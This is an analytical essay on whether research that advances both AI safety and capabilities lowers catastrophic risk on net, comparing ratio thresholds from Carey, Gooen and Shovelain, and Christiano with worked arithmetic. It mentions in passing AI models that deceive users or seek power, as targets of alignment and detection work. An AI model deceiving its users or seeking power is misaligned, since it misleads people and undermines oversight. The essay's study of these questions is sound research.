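# When research that advances both AI safety and AI capabilities reduces risk on net

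## Research with two effects, and what "on net" means

Some research makes artificial intelligence (AI) both safer and more capable. The standard example is training with human feedback, in which people rank a language model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they ranked highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-3. The new models made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that had to stick to a given text. Raters also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

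Getting a model to make up fewer facts improves safety. But the work also helps anyone who sells AI, because people prefer the resulting model to one more than a hundred times its size, and sales pay for stronger systems. People who fear that very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe therefore have to ask whether work like this makes the catastrophe less likely or mainly brings the dangerous systems sooner.

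### The basic terms

"Safety" means the knowledge people need for advanced AI to go well. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) splits safety research into four areas. Robustness means withstanding attacks and unusual situations, and monitoring means spotting hazards such as hidden functions in a model. Alignment means making the model itself less hazardous, for instance less prone to deceive or seek power. Systemic safety covers the organizations and societies around the model.

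"Capabilities" are what a system can do. Hendrycks and Mazeika mean general abilities: accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and decision-making in typical environments. Exactly what counts is disputed, but this rough definition is enough to start with.

A project's safety contribution is how much it adds to safety knowledge, and its capability contribution is how much it adds to the knowledge needed to build dangerously powerful AI. A mixed project makes both contributions. Arrival is the moment someone first builds AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

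"On net" refers to a comparison of two worlds. Write R for the probability that advanced AI ever causes a catastrophe. The project's effect is then

ΔR = R(with the project) − R(without the project).

The project's net sign is the sign of ΔR, which is negative if the project lowers risk and positive if the project raises it. ΔR compares risk with the project to risk without it, not risk before the project to risk after. A project can therefore lower risk even while risk rises every year for other reasons, as long as risk would have risen more without the project.

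### Differential technological development

Most thinking about this problem goes back to an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently cut short humanity's potential. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reprints the passage and comments on it paragraph by paragraph. Bostrom begins from the weakness of bans. If a technology has large commercial potential, somebody will probably develop it, and with some technologies a single breach of the ban could be fatal. What people can still influence is the speed at which technologies develop, and perhaps their order. So they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that blunt the hazards of other technologies. In biology that means vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors ahead of biological weapons. (Nielsen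 finds Bostrom too quick to dismiss bans: door locks do not stop a determined burglar, and people are still right to fit them.)

The order of inventions is not entirely fixed. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World might have escaped its great pandemics. Encryption is a current example. Quantum computers, once fully developed, will break nearly all the encryption now in use, and because this is foreseeable, engineers are already building replacements.

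Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea beyond technology to apply it to AI. According to a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, they argued that a good outcome from AI also depends on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies in the ordinary sense. They called the wider idea "differential intellectual progress". For AI, it means that work on safety should outpace work on capabilities, so that the first superhuman AI people develop is safe. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) brought the original idea into the literature on innovation policy and named AI and synthetic biology as promising places to use it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) extends the reasoning to AI systems that do AI research. It argues that such automation could speed up both safety and capabilities, but that safety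 is harder to measure and so may be harder to accelerate. If capabilities then outstrip the safeguards, the result could be a net harm.

The principle ranks separate technologies, so it works well for a funder choosing between a vaccine proposal and a weapons proposal. But a mixed project has to be funded or declined as a whole. A funder can't pay for the part of human feedback training that stops a model inventing facts without also paying for the part that makes it a better product. In the passage, Bostrom comes closest to addressing such projects when he remarks that developments which help offense and defense equally are "neutral from a security perspective", unless responsible countries make them. This assumes we can measure whether two gains are equal, and it leaves open what to do when they are not. AI is also about as general-purpose as a technology can be, and Sandberg concedes that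 the approach is least likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and often a complicated mix of good and bad.

The ranking can also change. Nielsen points out that Bostrom's 2002 text lists superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting, on the grounds that it would help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would list it now. In 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and few about AI, and Nielsen wonders how much such fashions affect which technologies people consider protective.

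### Two simple rules

Researchers need a rule they can apply to their current project. Two are in common use, and Hendrycks and Mazeika state both. The stricter rule is never to advance capabilities. The milder one is to advance safety more than capabilities, or in their words, to improve a "safety-capabilities ratio".

They start with a researcher who wants to raise a model's safety score. The researcher can raise that score alone, or raise it by making the model more capable in general. They call the capability gain in the second case a capabilities externality, because it is a side effect. A more capable model can do more harm as well as more good, so a higher safety score alone doesn't show that total risk fell. They therefore ask researchers to measure a method's effect on both the safety score and a proxy for general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition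 test. Their example is anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it anyway, so some of the improvement comes from ordinary progress. But some methods improve detection without changing accuracy much, and those are the methods they want safety researchers to look for.

The rules have a good motive. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), companies have an incentive to present ordinary capability gains as safety progress to improve their image, and researchers have an incentive to do so to get funding. Requiring people to report both effects makes this harder. The page *Safety and General Capabilities* in an AI safety textbook similarly advises researchers to watch for capabilities externalities and to "differentially accelerate safety".

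Some researchers ask how their own work meets the milder rule. In an appendix, *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on training AI with feedback from specialists, asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. It answers that better human feedback methods should help most on tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research, and so narrow the gap with easily specified tasks, where AI is already strong. The appendix also admits that further progress could feed into the most advanced systems, "hastening existential risk". It doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so a reader cannot tell from it which is larger.

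Neither rule follows from wanting less risk, as an invented example shows. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and a team has found a way to detect models that deceive their users. Publishing the method would cut the risk to 9% if it didn't affect when advanced AI arrives. But the method also helps engineers find faults in training, which brings that arrival forward by two weeks and adds back 0.1 of a percentage point. The risk is therefore 9.1% if the team publishes, and 10% if it follows the strict rule, "never advance capabilities", and doesn't publish.

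Hendrycks and Mazeika call the strict rule the more precautionary option and do not claim to have proved it. They defend it by noting that plenty of neglected safety problems need no new capabilities, and that the rest of the field will supply capabilities anyway. These are decent reasons to expect that a project that advances capabilities less is usually available, but they don't show whether a particular mixed project would raise or lower risk on net. A similar exchange took place in the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an essay defending early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One commenter argued that if others would not have done the work anyway, its capabilities externalities made it harmful on net. The reply was that a negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects", since most things have some negative effects.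 The logic is hard to dispute, but the comparison still has to be made.

The standard "advance safety more than capabilities" at least allows a comparison, but the result depends on the units. Suppose a project adds 10 points on an honesty test and 5 points on a mathematics test. Measured in points, it advances safety more. But if the field normally gains 10 points a year on the honesty test and 1 point a year on the mathematics test, the project equals one year of ordinary progress in safety and five years in capabilities. The choice of test matters just as much. Ouyang and colleagues found that training at first lowered scores on several public language benchmarks, even though raters liked the new answers much better.

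The rule would still fail with a common unit, because a unit of safety and a unit of capability may change risk by different amounts. Suppose a project adds two units of safety and one of capability, and compare two sets of assumptions.

| | Each unit of safety removes | Each unit of capability adds | Effect of the project on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gains are costly | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | +0.1 points |
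| Capability gains are cheap | 0.1 points | 0.05 points | −0.15 points |

The project passes the rule under both sets of assumptions but raises risk under the first. Under the second, a project with, for example, 1.5 units of capability and 1 unit of safety would fail the rule but still lower risk by 0.025 points.

Both rules also compare a model after the project with a model before it, but whether the project reduces risk on net depends on what would have happened without it. If a rival laboratory was six weeks away from the same capability gain, the project only brought that gain forward by six weeks. Likewise, the safety finding counts for less if somebody else was about to make it. The before-and-after scores are the same whether or not anyone else was close. Hendrycks and Mazeika do ask that safety research improve safety more than would have happened "by default", but in their worked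 case the default is the safety improvement that comes with a more accurate model, so they are still comparing models rather than what happens with and without the project.

### Three distinctions

Even people who agree to compare worlds can talk past each other, because "the effect of this research" can mean several things.

The next project in a line of research may have a different effect from the line as a whole. In a series of fifty studies of a new monitoring method, for example, the early ones might uncover most of the flaws worth finding and lower risk a good deal. By the fiftieth, there might be little left to learn about safety, while engineers are still learning how to make products reliable. The fifty-first study may well raise risk even though the first fifty together lowered it. Conversely, a line of work that did harm early on by showing the industry a lucrative technique may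 be worth continuing once everyone has the technique and only the safety questions remain. The total effect is useful for writing the history of the field, but a researcher choosing what to do next needs the marginal effect, which is the effect of adding one more project.

The size of a project's effect on risk matters as well as its sign. Suppose a funder backs ten projects, of which nine each lower risk by 0.01 points and one raises it by 0.5. The funder got the sign right nine times out of ten, but the ten projects together raised risk by 0.41 points. A project that lowers risk slightly may still be a poor use of a year if the same people could have spent it on something better.

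A claim about the safety field as a whole may not hold for a particular project. The essay on RLHF argues that capability gains from safety research should be a small part of all capability progress, because safety researchers are few and are not trying to speed things up, but that the details of a particular case can overturn this. Small effects can also add up. If a hundred projects each bring arrival forward by three days, each effect looks negligible, but together they bring it forward by about ten months.

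### The premise about earlier arrival

Research that advances both safety and capabilities involves a tradeoff only if it is bad, other things equal, for advanced AI to arrive earlier. The usual reason for thinking so is that safety work takes time, and any problem still unsolved when advanced AI arrives will not have been solved in time. If earlier arrival were not bad, capability gains would not add to risk, and any mixed project that taught people something useful about safety would reduce it.

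Some people dispute the premise because holding progress back now may only make it faster and more abrupt later, which could be worse. Others point to dangers other than AI. Sandberg describes the argument that humanity is already vulnerable, with some chance of disaster each year, and that safe superintelligence might end that vulnerability, which would favor a "cautious but speedy approach." Sandberg adds that this argument is still widely debated.

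Another objection is about values more than risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that faster development looks better to those who give priority to people already alive, since many of them will die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Someone can accept this and still think that earlier arrival raises the risk of catastrophe. The Convergence Analysis post makes the same distinction, noting that slowing a very slightly risky technology that would greatly improve people's lives reduces risk but may still be a mistake.

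## Comparing a project's ratio with a threshold

The two simple rules go wrong because they leave out how much a unit of safety and a unit of capability each change risk.

### The general condition

Let S be the world's total safety knowledge and C its total capability knowledge, each in units of research. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe, R, falls as S grows and rises as C grows. Write a for the fall in R from one more unit of safety, and b for the rise in R from one more unit of capability. (In calculus terms, a = −∂R/∂S and b = ∂R/∂C.) A mixed project adds s units to S and c units to C. If the project is small compared with the totals, a and b stay roughly constant, and

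ΔR ≈ b·c − a·s.

The project lowers risk when a·s is larger than b·c. If c is above zero, dividing both sides by a·c gives

s/c > b/a.

The quantity b/a is the threshold ratio. If c is zero, any safety contribution at all is enough.

The hypothetical project in the earlier table has a ratio of 2. The threshold is 3 when capability gains add a lot of risk and 0.5 when they add little, so the project fails in the first case and passes in the second.

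Every rule about ratios implies a claim about the size of the threshold, b/a. "Never advance capabilities" amounts to treating the threshold as infinite. "Advance safety more than capabilities" sets it at 1, if both are measured in the same unit. Some people defend a project by saying that it yields two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities, but that defense works only if the threshold is below 2. *A note about differential technological development* responds to this argument by pointing out that alignment also needs serial work, which extra people cannot speed up.

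The ratio shows whether a project raises or lowers risk but not by how much, so it is a poor way to rank projects. Suppose again that a unit of safety lowers risk by 0.1 points and a unit of capability raises it by 0.3. A project with one unit of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio and lowers risk by 0.1 points. A project with ten units of safety and one of capability has a ratio of 10 but lowers risk by 0.7 points.

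Estimating b/a requires a model of how risk arises. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory where danger rises with capability and safety knowledge scales down all later danger. The full model tracks danger month by month, but a single-period version is enough to find a threshold. Suppose the current risk is R, each unit of capability raises it by 2% of R, and each unit of safety lowers it by 1% of R. Then b is 0.02R and a is 0.01R, so R cancels and the threshold b/a is 2 whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

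Those percentages are made up, and nobody has better ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same kind of model, notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month. So *a* is unknown, and any threshold computed from it depends on an assumed value.

The condition also treats the two contributions as separate, although capability gains can help safety research. Before arguing against a race, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the view that stronger models give safety researchers more realistic systems to study and may eventually do some of the research themselves. If each unit of capability makes an extra e units of safety knowledge possible, the project's total safety contribution is s + e·c, and the condition becomes s/c > b/a − e. With a threshold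 of 3 and e equal to 0.5, a project would need a ratio of 2.5. Someone who thinks alignment progress comes mostly from better models will therefore accept projects that others reject, even if they agree on everything else.

### The world's own ratio as the threshold

The researcher Ryan Carey proposed a rule that needs no estimate of a or b. Carey supposes that a good outcome requires total safety work to exceed total capability work divided by some constant k:

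S > C/k.

This is the same as S/C > 1/k. If k is 20, for instance, the world needs more than one unit of safety for every 20 units of capability. Nobody knows k, but the higher S/C is, the more likely it is to exceed 1/k. A project therefore helps if it raises S/C.

After the project the ratio is (S + s)/(C + c). The project raises the ratio when

(S + s)/(C + c) > S/C.

Multiplying out gives S·C + s·C > S·C + S·c. The term S·C cancels, which leaves s·C > S·c, and so

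s/c > S/C.

The threshold is the world's ratio of safety to capability work. It applies to projects of any size because its derivation doesn't require the project to be small.

In Carey's example, 3% of the AI world's effort goes to safety and 97% to capabilities, so the threshold is 3/97, or about 0.031. A project that is half safety and half capabilities has a ratio of 1, about 32 times the threshold. Even a project that is 4% safety and 96% capabilities exceeds the threshold, with a ratio of about 0.042. Only projects with a smaller safety share than the world as a whole do harm.

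People apply the same arithmetic to training programs. If a field has 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capability researchers, a program that adds 500 people to each group raises the ratio of safety to capability researchers from 0.10 to 0.14. By this rule, the program helps even though half its graduates work on capabilities.

Carey concludes that the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about contributing to capabilities and a bit more about contributing enough to safety. But he names cases that could fall below even this low threshold. A technical researcher might fixate on a dangerous scheme outside the current paradigm, such as a system that improves itself. Someone studying when advanced AI will arrive might work out what drives progress and set off a trend toward more dangerous research. Someone who cares about safety might launch a large AI project for a government.

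### Checking the probability step

Carey also suggests holding log-uniform beliefs about the amounts of research required, which means treating each doubling of an amount as equally likely across some range. Within that range, Carey says, a linear increase in the ratio S/C gives a linear increase in the chance of safe AI.

This step needs a correction. Write r for S/C, and suppose that k is log-uniform between k₀ and k₁. The outcome is good when k is greater than 1/r, and the probability of that is

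P = (ln k₁ + ln r) / (ln k₁ − ln k₀).

P is linear in the logarithm of r. If k lies between 1 and 1,000, P is about 50% at Carey's ratio of 0.031 and about 60% at twice that ratio, 0.062. Adding another 0.031 raises P only to about 66%, and reaching 70% takes a second doubling. P would be linear in r only if the beliefs were uniform over the required ratio, 1/k.

The sign rule still holds, because ln r rises whenever r does, but the correction affects the size of the effect. A small project changes ln r by about s/S − c/C, which is the percentage increase in total safety minus the percentage increase in total capability. In a world with 3 units of safety and 97 of capability, adding 0.03 units of safety is a 1% increase, and adding 0.97 units of capability, also a 1% increase, would cancel it.

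The project's slight improvement to the ratio makes no difference outside the assumed range, where the world either already has far more safety work than it could need or could never have enough.

### Which ratio to use for the world

The world's ratio, which serves as the threshold, is hard to find. In Gan's reference scenario, the laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. If computing power were an accurate measure of research, the threshold would be 0.1. But Gan assumes that halving the computing power for capability research slows it only to about 71% of its former pace. The computing power a laboratory gives each kind of research can therefore be a poor guide to how much of that research it produces.

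The threshold should also be calculated from the totals at arrival, not today's. Suppose the world has so far done 3 units of safety work and 97 of capability work, and adds 40 units of safety and 60 of capability before arrival. The final totals are 43 and 157, so the threshold is 0.27. A project with a ratio of 0.1 falls short of that, even though it exceeds the 0.03 threshold that today's totals give.

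It is hard to say how likely such a turn toward safety is. When choosing a threshold, a researcher should give the most weight to possible futures where success and failure are close, because a project can change the outcome only in those. A pessimist might think the outcome will be close only if people become alarmed and put far more effort into safety. That person should use a higher threshold than the present mix of research suggests, even if they expect that mix to continue.

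### The work that remains as the threshold

An older rule, from Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), sets a much higher threshold. It is based on the research still to be done rather than the research people are doing. F is the research that remains before people know how to build friendly AI (FAI), meaning AI with values that humans would favor. G is the research that remains before people can build any kind of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every intellectual task a human can.

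They call F/G the friendliness ratio. Its inverse is the leakage ratio, which for a single project is the amount of AGI research it gives away per unit of friendly AI research.

The model has three assumptions:

1. Some fixed amount of research is enough to build an unfriendly AGI.
2. Some fixed amount of research is enough to build a friendly one.
3. If the world reaches the AGI amount first, it gets unfriendly AI, and if it reaches the friendly amount first, it gets friendly AI.

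A project reduces F by s and G by c. It helps if the rest of the world then needs less safety research per unit of capability research than before:

(F − s)/(G − c) < F/G.

Multiplying out and canceling, as before, gives s/c > F/G. This is equivalent to s/F > c/G, so a project has to complete a larger fraction of the remaining safety research than of the remaining capability research.

In the paper's main example, F is 2,000 units and G is 200, so the friendliness ratio is 10 and a project may leak at most 0.1 units of AGI research per unit of friendly AI research. The paper applies this limit to three illustrative projects.

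| Project | Friendliness ratio | Leakage ratio | Lowers risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat simulation | 6 | 0.17 | No |
| Math paper | 11 | 0.09 | Yes |
| Technical advocacy for friendly AI | 14 | 0.07 | Yes |

The rat simulation yields six times as much safety research as capability research and still does harm. In another example, AGI needs only 20 more units of research and friendly AI needs 2,000, so the threshold is 100 units of safety per unit of capability. A project that produces 20 units of safety and one of capability then makes matters worse, because it raises the ratio of remaining safety research to remaining capability research from 100 to 1,980/19, or about 104.

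Suppose a project contributes one unit of safety work and one unit of capabilities work, so that s/c is 1. It easily passes Carey's rule, which has a threshold of 0.031. But it fails Gooen and Shovelain's rule, which has a threshold of 10, because the ratio of remaining safety work to remaining capabilities work rises from 2,000/200 to 1,999/199, which is slightly more than 10. The thresholds differ by a factor of more than 300, largely because the two models imply different amounts of harm from bringing arrival forward.

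### Objections to counting what remains

The number 10 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Some readers of Gooen and Shovelain thought that safety might need less research than AGI. They argued that theorists could find a way to turn building friendly AI into an ordinary engineering problem, which later advances in AI would solve. If finding such a method took 50 units of safety research, with 200 units of AGI research still to go, the threshold would be 0.25 and a project with a ratio of 1 would pass. The reply was that the model already covers this case, since F is whatever amount of research turns out to be necessary. That is fair, but people who agree on the rule can still classify most projects differently, depending on how hard they think alignment is.

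Under the third assumption, the outcome depends entirely on whether safety or capabilities research finishes first. In the same discussion, one of the two authors called this assumption the most controversial of the three and "hopefully false". If people have a long time to work with an AGI as it develops and to correct its faults, finishing the safety research second need not be fatal. The author accepted that the model "isn't very useful" in that case.

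Other critics objected to the units. One argued that research does not pile up like points in a video game, because safety and AGI each require certain key insights, and some insights serve both. The model can count an insight that serves both as a contribution to each, but it can't represent an insight that nothing else can replace. If alignment depends on one missing idea, twenty minor papers may add up to more units than the idea and still leave the problem unsolved. Adding up contributions makes more sense when the work consists of many separate problems that all need solving, and solving one does little to help with the others.

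The same critics asked how anyone would measure F and G. Gooen and Shovelain present their equations as a foundation for later estimates but give no estimates. A defender in the discussion answered that even without measurements, the model helps people see which quantities to look for. That is a reasonable argument for writing the model down, but not for using it to reject a particular project.

### A group that has to finish in time

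The paper's second model concerns a group that wants to make sure friendly AI comes first. It adds the assumptions that research proceeds at a steady rate and that the group's work and everyone else's do not affect each other's speed.

Let the group produce Fᵢ units of safety research and Gᵢ units of capability research a year, and let everyone else produce Fₑ and Gₑ. The safety research will be complete after F/(Fᵢ + Fₑ) years and the AGI research after G/(Gᵢ + Gₑ) years. The group succeeds if the safety research takes less time. Writing f for the friendliness ratio F/G and rearranging, this requires

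Fᵢ > f·Gᵢ + (f·Gₑ − Fₑ).

The term in brackets is the safety research the group must do even if it leaks nothing. The term f·Gᵢ is what it must add to make up for its own leaks. When others do very little safety research, the bracket is roughly f·Gₑ. If the group leaks l units of capability research for each unit of safety research, the requirement becomes

Fᵢ > f·Gₑ/(1 − f·l).

Gooen and Shovelain work through a case that corresponds to a friendliness ratio of 10 and outside capability research of 10 units a year. With no leaks, the group must produce 100 units of safety research a year, ten times the world's output of AGI research. It must produce 200 units a year if the leakage ratio is 0.05, and 1,000 if it is 0.09, the figure for the math paper. At 0.1, no amount of work is enough.

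A group could therefore fail even if all its projects pass the first model's test, because passing means only that each project helps. The requirement also gets harder to meet over time. If outsiders keep producing 10 units of AGI research a year and nobody makes progress on safety, after ten years G falls from 200 to 100. The friendliness ratio doubles to 20, and the math paper and the advocacy, with ratios of 11 and 14, now fall below it as well.

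### When beating the average is not enough

One of Gooen's later objections to Carey's rule was that even a world with 100 safety researchers for every capability researcher might fail. A hundred people working on capabilities could cause a disaster before ten thousand people working on safety found a plan to prevent it.

Carey's model allows for that. If k is 1/1,000, avoiding disaster takes a thousand units of safety for each unit of capability, so a world with a ratio of 100 falls far short. But a project with a ratio of 200 would still move that world in the right direction. The example shows that a lopsided majority may not be enough, which is compatible with Carey's claim about which way a project moves the odds.

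Gooen's other objection is more damaging. If the average project does a lot of harm, then doing less harm than average is still doing harm. Whether this applies depends on what would happen if the world did slightly more of all its present research. Suppose it did 1% more of everything, in the same proportions. Safety knowledge would grow by 0.01·S and capability knowledge by 0.01·C, and risk would change by

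0.01·(b·C − a·S).

This is positive exactly when the true threshold, b/a, is higher than the world's ratio, S/C. In Carey's model the change is zero, because growing both totals by 1% doesn't change S/C. Carey's rule is therefore right if growing the whole field in its present proportions wouldn't change the risk. If that growth would raise risk, Gooen is right, and some projects with better ratios than the world's still do harm.

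How much the objection matters depends on how quickly the need for safety grows with capability. Suppose the safety required rises with the square of capability, so that a good outcome needs S > C²/k. A small project then helps only if s/S is more than twice c/C, which doubles the threshold from 0.031 to 0.062. A project split evenly between safety and capabilities still far exceeds that threshold. To reject it, someone has to believe that the true threshold is more than 32 times the world's present ratio. People who think AI companies are heading for disaster with hardly any of the necessary safety work done may well believe that.

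### Ratios applied to real research

Outside these models, researchers often use the idea of a ratio without computing one. The 2023 essay *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* criticizes the habit of classifying a technique as either alignment work or capability work. It argues that most alignment techniques for present-day systems both shorten the time until advanced AI arrives and improve the chance of success.

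The essay applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback and concludes that the method advances both safety and capabilities. Its complaint is that the method gives too little alignment for the acceleration it causes, because it helps a lot with the kind of alignment companies need to sell a product but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone. The ratio therefore depends on how s is measured. Human feedback may have a high ratio if s counts every improvement in a model's behavior, but a low one if s counts only knowledge that would help with far more powerful systems, even though c is the same.

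The essay gives no threshold, and it measures one effect in time and the other in the chance of success. Before calling a ratio too low, someone must decide how much the chance of success would have to rise to make up for losing a month.

The essay predicts that someone who joins an AI company to work on alignment will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their friends. That is risky because small errors matter most near the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a researcher estimates a project's ratio at 1.1. If the capability contribution is really 20% larger than the researcher thinks, the true ratio is about 0.92 and the project does harm. The essay predicts that people with many ideas, who drop weak ones easily, will end up with better ratios than people attached to one big idea. They can also leave a wider margin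 above the threshold.

### Putting both quantities on a map

Shovelain returned to the subject in 2020 with David Kristoffersson, and the two proposed plotting the world's position on a chart. The horizontal axis shows how far the world is from unfriendly AI, and the vertical axis shows how far it is from friendly AI. The world starts somewhere in the upper right and moves as research advances. When either distance reaches zero, the outcome is permanent.

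The 2015 example starts 200 units from unfriendly AI on the horizontal axis and 2,000 units from friendly AI on the vertical axis. If the world does 3 units of safety for every 97 of capability, it reaches unfriendly AI after completing only about 6 of the 2,000 units to friendly AI. To reach friendly AI first, its path has to be steeper than the straight line from its starting point to the origin. That line's slope, 10, is the friendliness ratio. A project is a small step left by c and down by s, and it helps if the step is steeper than the line.

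The chart makes some disagreements easier to locate. Two researchers may agree about what a project contributes but disagree about whether it is a good idea, because they place the world at different points on the chart. For example, one may think friendly AI is 2,000 units away and the other 100, while both put unfriendly AI at 200. The first researcher's threshold is then 10 and the second's is 0.5, so the first should reject a project with a ratio of 1 and the second should accept it. Kristoffersson and Shovelain use a similar pair of starting points to show that the same intervention might come in time from one and too late from the other.

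Kristoffersson and Shovelain list several ways to measure distance on the chart, including hours of work, actual time and probability, and they suggest trying more than one. They also want to represent position and path as probabilities, since nobody knows either exactly. If progress depends on a few insights, the world may barely move on the chart for years and then jump.

A project can also change how much safety research the rest of the field does per unit of capability research, and the project's own s and c don't include that effect. Suppose 200 units of capability research remain before arrival and the field does one unit of safety for every ten of capability, so it will complete 20 units of safety. A project adds one unit of safety and 0.05 of capability. Its ratio is 20, twice the threshold in the 2015 example. But suppose it also makes a line of capability research fashionable, and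 the field then does one unit of safety for every eleven of capability. By arrival the field will have done about 18.2 units of safety, and the project's own unit brings the total to 19.2, less than if nobody had done the project. Carey's worry about research that sets off a dangerous trend is about this kind of effect.

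## What an earlier arrival costs

Nobody has measured how much a unit of capability adds to risk. But if a capability gain does harm mainly by leaving less time for safety research, then the harm can be measured as the research that people no longer get to do. The benefit and harm of a mixed project are then both amounts of safety research, so comparing them takes only arithmetic.

### Counting the lost work

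The calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. Advanced AI arrives when the world's capability knowledge reaches some fixed amount.
2. Around the time of arrival, the world does g units of capability work and f units of safety work a year.
3. The project doesn't change how fast anyone else works.
4. Risk depends on how many units of safety work the world has done by arrival, no matter who did them or when.

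A project that contributes c units of capability puts the world c units ahead, and the world stays c units ahead until arrival. Without the project, people would have needed another c/g years to do the last c units. Arrival therefore comes c/g years sooner, and the world misses the f·c/g units of safety work it would have done in that time. The project's net effect on total safety work is

s − f·c/g,

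which is positive when

s/c > f/g.

The threshold is the ratio of safety work to capability work at arrival. It doesn't depend on how much a unit of safety work lowers risk, because that amount is the same for the units the project adds and the units lost to the earlier arrival.

If a project contributes 1 unit of safety work and 5 units of capability work, and the world does 100 units of capability work a year at arrival, the project brings arrival forward by 0.05 years, or about 18 days. If the world is doing 3 units of safety work a year by then, it loses 0.15 units, and the project leaves it 0.85 units better off. If the world is doing 30 units a year, it loses 1.5 units, and the project leaves it 0.5 units worse off. The project's ratio of safety to capability is 0.2 in both cases, but the threshold for reducing risk rises from 0.03 to 0.3, because an earlier arrival loses more safety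 work when people are doing more of it near the end.

Today's pace would give the wrong answer. Suppose the world now does 20 units of capability work a year and will do 100 a year at arrival. A lead of 5 units is worth three months at the present pace, but by arrival the world covers 5 units in 18 days, so 18 days is all the project takes away. (If the extra 5 units also speed up later capability work, the lead grows in the meantime and the loss is larger.)

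### Why the two ratio rules disagree

Carey's rule gave a threshold of 0.031 and Gooen and Shovelain's gave 10. The lost-time calculation shows when each is right.

Suppose again that F units of safety work and G units of capability work remain. Arrival is G/g years away, and by then the world will have done f·G/g units of safety work. The race is tied if that equals F, that is, if f/g equals F/G. So in a tied race, the lost-time threshold is the same as Gooen and Shovelain's. It is also the same as Carey's if the world keeps the same mix of research throughout, because the ratio of the totals at arrival is then also f/g.

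The rules give different answers when the race between safety and capability isn't close. Suppose 2,000 units of safety work and 200 of capability remain, and the world does 3 units of safety for every 97 of capability. It then finishes about 6 units of safety work before arrival, and a project with one unit of each raises that to about 7. Carey is right that the world ends up with more safety knowledge, but it needed 2,000 units and fails either way. The project could change the outcome only if the world were on course to finish roughly 2,000 units of safety work in the time it takes to do 200 of capability. In that case f/g would be about 10, and the project would add 1 unit of safety work but lose 10 by making arrival earlier.

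Carey's rule treats the mix of research the world will adopt as known and the amount of safety the world needs as uncertain. Gooen and Shovelain's rule does the opposite. Someone unsure of both should average f/g over the scenarios in which the race is close, weighting each scenario by its chance of producing a close race.

Weighting worlds by likely impact, as a reply to Carey recommended, can change whether a project is worth doing. Suppose a researcher gives a 90% chance to a quiet world with 3 units of safety work a year at arrival, and a 10% chance to an alarmed world with 30. The chance of a close race is only 1% in the quiet world, because safety is usually far behind, and 36% in the alarmed world. A close race in the alarmed world is therefore four times as likely overall (3.6% against 0.9%). The project with 1 unit of safety and 5 of capability gains 0.85 units in the quiet world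 and loses 0.5 in the alarmed one. Giving the alarmed world four times the weight produces an average loss of 0.23 units, so the researcher should drop the project despite being 90% sure that it would add to safety.

### An exchange rate between safety and time

Paul Christiano, who wrote *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* and did much of the early work it defends, rejects the ratio as the measure of a project's worth. Christiano proposes a difference instead:

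value = (safety progress) − X · (acceleration).

The exchange rate X is the amount of safety progress needed to make up for arrival coming one unit of time earlier. Under the four assumptions above, X equals f, the yearly rate of safety work at arrival. If f is 30 units of safety progress a year, making up for arrival coming a month earlier takes 2.5 units.

X can be larger than f if extra time is also useful for other things, such as governments passing laws. X would be smaller if slower progress now leads to faster progress later. Christiano expects this catch-up to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding human feedback. If four fifths of each delay disappears this way, a project that seems to make advanced AI arrive ten days earlier really makes it arrive two days earlier.

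The linear form also avoids the problem with ranking projects by the ratio. Christiano prefers 10 units of safety with 1 of capability to 1 unit of safety with none, where each unit takes similar labor to discover. In the lost-time calculation, the safety-only project is better only if one unit of capability causes the loss of more than 9 units of safety. For that to happen, the world would have to be doing more than nine times as much safety work as capability work at arrival, which almost nobody expects. The comparison assumes that the researcher can do only one of the two projects. If the larger project took ten times as long, doing ten safety-only projects in that time would be better.

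### How much safety research speeds things up

Christiano also roughly estimates that if 10% of AI researchers work on safety without worrying about helping capabilities, they will speed up the whole field by less than 1%. Adding 10% more people who work directly on capabilities would speed it up by perhaps 3%, because each additional researcher contributes less and progress also depends on computing power. Safety researchers would add less than that because they are not aiming for speed.

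A field that runs 1% faster for ten years reaches the same point about 36 days early. If safety researchers work at a steady pace over the decade, losing those 36 days reduces their total output by 1%. A rule against any side effect on capabilities is therefore worth following only if it reduces their output by less than 1%. If their pace at the end of the decade is five times their average, the threshold rises to 5%. Even 5% is a small loss to expect from a rule that would put whole topics off limits, and Christiano thinks robustness, honesty and even interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) all have some commercial side effects.

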